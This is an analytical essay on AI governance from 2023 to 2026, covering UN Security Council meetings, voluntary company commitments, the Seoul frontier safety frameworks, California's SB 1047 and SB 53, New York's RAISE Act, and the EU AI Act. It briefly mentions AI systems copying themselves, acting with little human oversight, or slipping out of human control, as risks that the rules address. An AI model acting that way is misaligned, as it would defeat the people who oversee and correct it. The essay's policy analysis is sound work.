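Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant minister who had spoken in July, and Ferit Hoxha, Albania's ambassador, chaired the meeting. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023) lists among the briefers Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, and Rahaf Harfoush, a digital anthropologist on Guterres's new advisory body. The Government of Albania (2023) argued that chatbots and online anonymity had helped raise hate and harassment to new levels. It added that human moderation had proved flawed and expensive, and that major platforms were gradually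 moving away from it.

The Emirates set out its priorities for a global framework on AI at the meeting. Sharjah 24's *UAE participates in UNSC meeting on impact of AI on hate speech* (2023) reported that Sharaf wanted the framework to respect national and regional differences and avoid widening the economic gap between rich and poor countries. In July he had also warned against regulation heavy enough to hold back innovation.

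There is no sign that the meeting produced a text. In August 2025, Security Council Report listed only three Council documents on AI: the presidential statement of October 2024 and the records of the two formal meetings.

### October 2024: a statement about science

Switzerland wrote that statement during its presidency. Members were still negotiating the draft the weekend before the meeting and had put it under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless someone objects by a deadline (Security Council Report, 2024). On the morning of 21 October, four experts briefed the Council on scientific developments that might affect peace and security, including quantum technology and artificial general intelligence. The Council then adopted the statement unanimously in a separate session (United Nations, 2024). The UN's video of that session, *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments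 on international peace and security* (2024), runs for just over two minutes.

The *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) begins by reaffirming the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security, and says that scientific developments can help the Council fulfil it. Its main commitment is to consider scientific advances more systematically, particularly their effects on peace and security. Security Council Report and the Swiss delegation both summarise this as a promise about scientific advances in general, without mentioning AI.

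The general wording probably helped make it acceptable. Russia had questioned the discussion of AI in July 2023, but it joined the consensus. Two months after that, it rejected the discussion outright. A promise to consider science more systematically is also hard to break, because the Council can keep it by holding another briefing.

The Council had agreed on texts about technology before. A resolution of March 2020 and a presidential statement of May 2021 supported using new technologies to make peacekeepers safer and better informed. Tools for the UN's own missions are an easier subject for the members than limits on what their own companies and armies may build.

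### LeCun and Li at the second meeting

The United States called the second formal meeting on AI as a signature event of its December 2024 presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the United States asked in its concept note how countries could reduce the risks of AI without creating a patchwork of rules that hampered innovation and kept AI's benefits from developing countries. It also asked about safeguards for military AI.

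LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the Council a much more reassuring account than Clark had. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said that existing systems did not understand the physical world and could not really reason or plan, a description that newer models soon made outdated. He expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, but thought that guardrails would keep such systems under human control.

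The comparison with textbooks conflicts with Amodei's Senate testimony about the misuse of biology. Amodei had given few details in public, and LeCun gave the Council no study, so the members had little basis for choosing between them.

Clark and LeCun shared one concern, that a handful of companies might control AI. Clark wanted governments to test the companies' systems and hold the developers accountable, while LeCun wanted the underlying models to be free and open-source so that people everywhere could adapt them. LeCun also wanted countries to pool cultural material and computing power to train a free model for everyone, and to align their regulations so as not to hinder open-source development.

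Each proposal suited the speaker's employer. Anthropic sold access to models that it kept on its own servers, while Meta gave away the LLaMA family, which LeCun said people had downloaded 650 million times. Open release spreads control more widely, but it weakens the kind of regulation that Altman and Amodei had requested. An agency can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. LeCun agreed that models needed rigorous testing, including attempts to make them misbehave, but he did not ask governments to require it.

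Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, shared the worry about concentration and asked governments to respond by investing in AI as well as regulating it. She proposed an international research institute that would pool resources and set norms for responsible development. This was close to Clark's idea of a shared effort, but she put less emphasis on holding companies accountable. Neither Li nor LeCun, the other outside expert, asked the Council for a binding rule on frontier labs.

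### Blinken's offer and Russia's refusal

Blinken described a bigger role for the Council than DeLaurentis had in 2023. He said that its members had to use their collective power to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". But he did not say which norms the Council should enforce, or circulate a draft. Most of the measures he listed came from elsewhere, including voluntary commitments by American companies, a code of conduct from the Group of Seven and a new network of government AI safety institutes. He spoke a month before the Biden administration ended, so he could not promise any follow-up from Washington.

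Fu Cong, China's ambassador, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and called for risk assessment, testing and different levels of control for different categories of AI. He repeated China's objections to rules written by a few countries and to technological "small enclaves with high walls". The United States and China could therefore both endorse testing and human control while disagreeing about who should write the rules and who should have access to the technology.

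Russia had hardened its position. Ambassador Vasily Nebenzia said that the Council was not "the appropriate platform" for AI, and that world leaders had left the Council out of the arrangements they agreed on at a UN summit that September. He accused the United States of writing rules for others and exempting itself. As evidence, he pointed out that Washington had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies eight days earlier.

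Several smaller countries asked for stronger measures. Algeria wanted a binding framework to prevent unlawful uses of military AI, "not tomorrow, not next year, but now". Ecuador raised the possibility of an international regulator for AI's physical components, which could resemble chip tracking. South Korea's ambassador warned that future threats could come from AI outside human control as well as from people who abused it. Slovenia asked the Council to hold more briefings and deal with AI within its existing mandates, and cited reports that AI was helping to choose targets in Gaza.

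Guyana urged the Council to consider how to advance the recommendations speakers had made that day. The meeting produced no text, and members did not agree on a procedure for following up on the recommendations.

### What happened to Guterres's proposals

By the time of the second meeting, Guterres had made progress on some of his 2023 proposals, almost entirely outside the Council.

| Proposal in July 2023 | Position at the end of 2024 |
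|---|---|
| A new UN entity to help govern AI | Guterres's advisory body did not recommend an agency for the time being. Governments agreed instead to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. |
| Negotiations on norms for military AI | The General Assembly adopted a resolution on 24 December 2024, which Russia had opposed in committee. |
| A treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons without human control | There was no treaty. Nebenzia said that the expert group working on the issue had not even agreed on terminology. |
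| A principle that people must control nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use them. |
| A global framework for AI in counter-terrorism | Guterres did not mention it in his December 2024 briefing. |

Guterres reminded the Council in December 2024 that he had supported a new UN entity, but did not call for one again. He urged governments to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue quickly. A panel that informs governments about AI is close to the first stage Hassabis suggested in 2023.

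According to Security Council Report, the advisory body had concluded that governments might need a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks from AI became more serious.

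## 2023 and 2024: voluntary commitments come first, and a binding bill fails

Governments responded to the calls of 2023 mainly by asking the companies for voluntary commitments. Seven companies made a first set at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen made a more demanding set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Between the two, President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models but did not require them to meet any safety standard. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have enforced similar commitments with penalties. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it, Anthropic gave it qualified support, and the governor vetoed it.

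### The White House commitments, clause by clause

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What the text left open |
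|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To probe their models for dangerous behaviour, with outside help, on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and self-copying | What result would stop a release |
| 2. Information sharing | To join or set up a forum for safety standards | Whether a company must tell anyone about a specific danger |
| 3. Security | To limit access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and watch for theft by insiders | How strong the protection must be, beyond what a company gives its other valuable secrets |
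| 4. Outside reports | To offer bounties or prizes to people who find flaws | Whether the company must fix the flaws |
| 5. Labelling | To develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made audio and images | A deadline |
| 6. Public reports | To publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models | Which models are significant, and which results are too dangerous to publish |
| 7. Research on social harms | To support work on bias, privacy and child protection, and to empower safety teams | How much money or authority this takes |
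| 8. Public benefit | To support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | How much support is enough |

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The companies' existing products were therefore exempt, as they would have been under the licensing scheme Altman had described in May. A company that stayed slightly behind the frontier could also have kept releasing new models without being bound by the testing commitment. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

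The document named no monitor and set no penalty, so a company that broke a promise faced bad publicity at most. A company that lied to customers about its safety work might have faced a deceptive-practices case, but consumer law already made that possible. On the day of the announcement, AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

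The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress passed no such law in 2023 or 2024.

### The executive order and its threshold

Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

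Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold. The order therefore targeted the next generation of models, as the company chiefs had asked.

The reporting duty was binding, but a developer could still release a model that did badly in testing, as long as it reported the result. In a letter the following August, OpenAI (2024) described the order as including voluntary commitments that the company had "signed on to", which understates the order's force. The duty ended after less than fifteen months, when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

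### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed in a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they would work together on the risks. The United States and China both signed, less than four months after China had complained to the Security Council about exclusive clubs. Russia did not take part. As host, Britain could choose its guests, but Russia's permanent seat guarantees it a vote in the Security Council.

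Several leading companies also agreed at Bletchley that governments could help test their models before release. The agreement did not include China, and neither it nor the declaration was legally binding.

The follow-up summit in Seoul produced the most demanding promises of the period. AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies. They included all seven companies in the first White House group, along with Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China.

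Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless it is reduced. One threshold might be a model giving an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. The company would also explain how it would check whether a model was near a threshold and what safeguards it would add. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

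This resembles the condition a licensing agency might impose, except that the company chooses the threshold, judges whether its own model has crossed it, and can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The promise also doesn't solve the collective action problem, since rivals could set their thresholds higher.

Shared thresholds would help with this, and governments took up the idea. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop them. The law firm Freshfields noted that China was not one of the 27. The French summit ended without any shared thresholds.

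### How well the companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers bounties for finding flaws, and scored each company by the percentage it met. They used only evidence that each company had itself made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

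The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, which were the first thing Amodei had asked the Senate to secure. The average there was 17 per cent, eleven companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators.

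Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. A zero may therefore be unfair. Other scores were generous. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks on the commitment to label them, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined the commitment.

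A company could have been doing what it promised before it signed, so even a perfect score would not show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, well above the companies that joined later. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments better suited the first group's existing practices.

The Seoul promises are easier to check, because they had a deadline and required a published document. A week after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part. The group gave its highest grade, a B minus, to Anthropic, and found every company's risk thresholds vague.

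More frameworks appeared later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, counts four more signatories and twelve companies with published policies. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

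Many of the published frameworks commit the companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found the wording too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to establish afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Anthropic's framework scored 34 per cent.

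By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, still judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

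Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, and the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse part of version 3.0. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it also lets a company avoid breaking a commitment by changing it, which a law would not allow.

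### What SB 1047 would have required

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have made many of these promises enforceable in California. He said it codified commitments that the largest companies had already made. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), he argued in hearings that nobody could know who would run the companies in five years, or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

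The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Biden's order used the same computing threshold. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and a large amount of computing power on further training of such a model.

Before training, the developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. It would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and follow it. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or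 from crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

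The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation, or sued for damages. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum civil penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for repeat violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. A company that expected to earn billions by releasing first might have accepted such a fine, so court orders and damages would probably have been the greater deterrent.

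SB 1047 contained versions of three measures Altman had asked for in 2023: a compute threshold, safety testing and independent audits. It left out the licensing requirement he had proposed, and developers would have designed their own tests, whereas he had wanted an agency to set them.

The bill's rule on release closely resembled the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks could not be reduced. The main difference was that a court could have overruled the company's judgement of what was reasonable.

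### What the companies said

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but argued that the federal government should regulate it and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. That is largely fair, since Kwon mentions the safety protocols and enforcement powers only to argue that they should be handled federally.

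Anthropic had offered in July to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and the August amendments included some of Anthropic's requests. They dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved some of its functions to an existing state agency. They also narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. Opponents had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, which Wiener called false.

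In a letter Amodei signed on the same day as OpenAI's, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It thought the main benefit was that every large developer would have to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Anthropic pointed out that nothing at the time prevented a company from making misleading statements about its protocol or its test results.

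Anthropic's position had also softened since 2023, when Amodei asked the Senate for a standard that models must pass before release. A year later, the company wrote in a letter that the field was too young for the state to prescribe rules and enforce them before any harm occurs. It preferred to make companies liable if poor precautions led to a catastrophe, and suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years. The change is defensible, because Amodei had already said that the science of testing was in its infancy. But Anthropic also warned in the letter that serious misuse could be possible within one to three years, so prescriptive rules might have come too late.

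Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup. A committee analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended. Meta objected in June that the bill would require companies to meet testing standards that did not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta also considered the duties unrealistic for open-source developers, who cannot control how others use the models they release. Meta's opposition was consistent with its earlier position, since its leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

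Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill. In a post on 26 August, quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote, "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," and concluded that California should probably pass it. Six months later, xAI was one of the companies that had not fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

Venture capitalists at Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator portrayed the bill as regulatory capture, a way for large AI companies to shut out competitors. That objection fits the facts poorly. Transformer noted during the campaign that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill.

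Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who worked on governance, told reporters that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

### The case for opposing a state bill

A company can oppose SB 1047 and still sincerely want federal or international rules. Amodei worried most that AI would help people make biological weapons, and federal agencies hold much of the secret knowledge needed to test for that danger. Few experts understand both weapons and AI, and OpenAI argued that states competing for them would weaken everyone's oversight. If many states passed different laws, companies might spend more on reconciling them than on making models safer.

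A state also cannot negotiate a treaty with China or vote in the Security Council, so only the federal government can pursue an international inspectorate like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, so the opposition did not come only from industry.

But Congress could have overridden SB 1047 with a federal law, so the bill did not force a choice between state and federal rules. Until Congress acted, the alternative to the bill was the existing voluntary commitments. Anthropic agreed that in theory the federal government might be best placed to handle these matters, but it supported the bill partly because it doubted that Congress would act in time.

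In its letter, OpenAI also endorsed three bills in Congress. OpenAI said one would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, one would widen access to research resources and one would strengthen the AI workforce. None would have set a safety requirement for a frontier lab. The letter shows that OpenAI preferred federal policy, but it is weak evidence that the company wanted a binding federal rule soon.

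### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final version by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate by 29 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to the bill's criteria for which models to cover. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

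The first objection has some merit. A state agency could have updated the compute threshold from 2027, but only a new law could have lowered the $100 million minimum. At the rate of algorithmic progress Amodei had estimated, training that costs $100 million in one year would cost $12.5 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. The law would then not have covered equally capable models. But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left California without such a law for any of them.

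Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public.

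## 2025: Washington and some companies turn away from licensing

Less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the new president, Donald Trump, withdrew the main binding duty the federal government had imposed on frontier labs. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous", and that summer several of the largest companies lobbied unsuccessfully for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. By the end of 2025 California, New York and the European Union all had binding rules for frontier developers, but none required a licence.

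### The revocation and the Paris summit

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Developers no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs or the results of their safety tests. Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to let a federal institute test their models, but only under voluntary agreements.

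Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy in February at the Paris summit, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that he told delegates he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that he warned too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

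Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) reported 61 signatories to the closing statement, including China, France, Germany and India. The United States and Britain did not sign, although both had signed the Bletchley declaration 15 months earlier. Britain said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, whereas Vance had complained about regulation. John Tasioulas, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, thought Britain was also aligning itself with Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU.

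The statement was not binding, so the refusal did not block any safety rule. Some who wanted stronger rules also disliked the statement. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it was so vague, and that Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". After the refusal, though, company chiefs could be fairly sure that the US government would not press them to accept binding rules.

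### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee with executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. In 2023 he had proposed an agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", his "number one" recommendation according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. At the 2025 hearing the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's (2025) transcript, *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*.

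Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed process, which hardly anyone would defend. But Altman did not add that he still wanted a narrower one for the most powerful models. He was also less supportive of government standards than before. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set them, he said, "I don't think we need it," though he thought it could help. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman now wanted the industry to develop standards before a government body adopted them.

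Altman supported some rules but rejected giving a regulator the power to keep a model off the market until it passed testing. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good". He said he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He also called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process.

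His main evidence was that a long pre-release process delayed new OpenAI products in Europe. This is weak evidence about licensing. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect and don't include advance approval, so the delays probably came mainly from other laws, such as those on data protection.

Brad Smith of Microsoft, which had also endorsed licences for the most capable models in 2023, warned against "pre-approval requirements" too.

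### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states. Altman said he was not sure what that meant, but that a single, light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Cruz was probably referring to a proposal that a House committee published in draft three days later.

Under the wording in Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025), for ten years no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban went far beyond frontier labs and also covered laws on matters such as AI in hiring and housing. The campaign group Public Citizen estimated that it would block more than 200 state laws.

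Congress often replaces state laws with a national standard, as it did for trucking and food labels. This clause would have overridden state laws without replacing them, which Congress has almost never done, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

The House passed the ban on 22 May as part of Trump's budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, after exempting laws that carry criminal penalties. In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but every provision has to affect the budget. Cruz therefore tied the ban to money for broadband. In the final drafts, a state that accepted money from a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws, and could have lost its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme if it broke the condition. Poorer states would have found the offer hardest to refuse. Montana's share of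 the existing programme equalled 22 per cent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 per cent for New York.

Most of the big companies wanted Congress to override state laws in some form, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked for this in submissions to the White House that spring. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework to replace the state laws, while Google asked for one focused on frontier models and national security. Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise the subject. But by June a trade association was lobbying for the ban on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*.

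They argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules. Obsolete found little evidence that state laws contradicted each other, and noted that a company can usually comply with the strictest. One supporter of the ban replied that state bills defined AI in 57 different ways. Working through those definitions costs money even if the laws don't conflict, but that is a bigger problem for a start-up than for OpenAI or Google.

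Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times on 5 June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument", because AI might transform the world within two years and nobody could predict what would happen in ten. He understood the worry about inconsistent laws, but objected that states would be unable to act while the federal government had no policy of its own.

Amodei proposed a binding federal transparency standard instead. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and disclose what they had done to reduce the risks they found. These requirements were weaker than the compulsory tests he had requested in 2023. He was also willing to let the standard override state laws once Congress had passed it. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade group that had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national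 standards existed.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and the use of people's likenesses. She abandoned it after groups on the left and right attacked it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, report that the only vote to keep it, which Thom Tillis cast after four in the morning, may have been a mistake.

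Senators agreed about AI less than the margin suggests. Blackburn worried about children and Nashville's musicians, while other Republicans worried about states' rights. Once the ban had clearly lost, its supporters had no reason to vote for it.

### The December order against state laws

Trump tried again by executive order on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety.

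A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump needed either the courts to strike the laws down or Congress to override them, which Congress had just refused to do. *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, by Latham & Watkins lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), predicts legal hurdles and calls the order's full impact uncertain.

One instruction required the Commerce Department to look for laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This particularly threatened rules on frontier labs, because California's new law mainly requires disclosure.

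### Binding rules in California, New York and Europe

Newsom signed that law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, about a week after Trump's order. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
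|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in scope | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds | Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful, normally those above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data; for the most powerful, also test for and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents |
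| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It does not require annual audits or a way to shut a model down, and does not bar a company from releasing a dangerous model. Each company sets its own risk thresholds and can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Metaverse Law notes that the law also protects whistleblowers.

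SB 53's main effect is to make part of the Seoul commitments enforceable, since the largest developers now have to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which closes a gap Anthropic pointed out in 2024.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat labs as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Once the bill was law, OpenAI welcomed its provisions for alignment with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical of state regulation of frontier models.

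Vague frameworks may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The RAISE Act was originally stronger than SB 53. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. A trade group whose members include Meta and IBM called that version unworkable, and Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that it was too broad. Hochul agreed to sign only after legislative leaders accepted a rewrite that was based largely on SB 53, removed the ban on releasing such models, and cut the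 fines by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result but still asked for a federal law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 has, and it is setting up a new office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

The EU can penalize a company that breaks its rules far more heavily than California can. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would come to nearly $5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but the company does not need the Commission's approval before releasing one.

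The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how developers could meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it meets the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest as harmful to innovation.

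By the time OpenAI signed the code, the law's duties were unavoidable and the code was the easiest way to meet them, so its signature doesn't necessarily mean it had come to like a law it once lobbied to weaken.

### Political spending

From the second half of 2025, AI companies and their leaders also put large sums into the November 2026 midterm elections. Most of the money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on advertising but cannot give to candidates directly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published that September, reported over $180 million in donations to super PACs and to non-profits that hide their donors.

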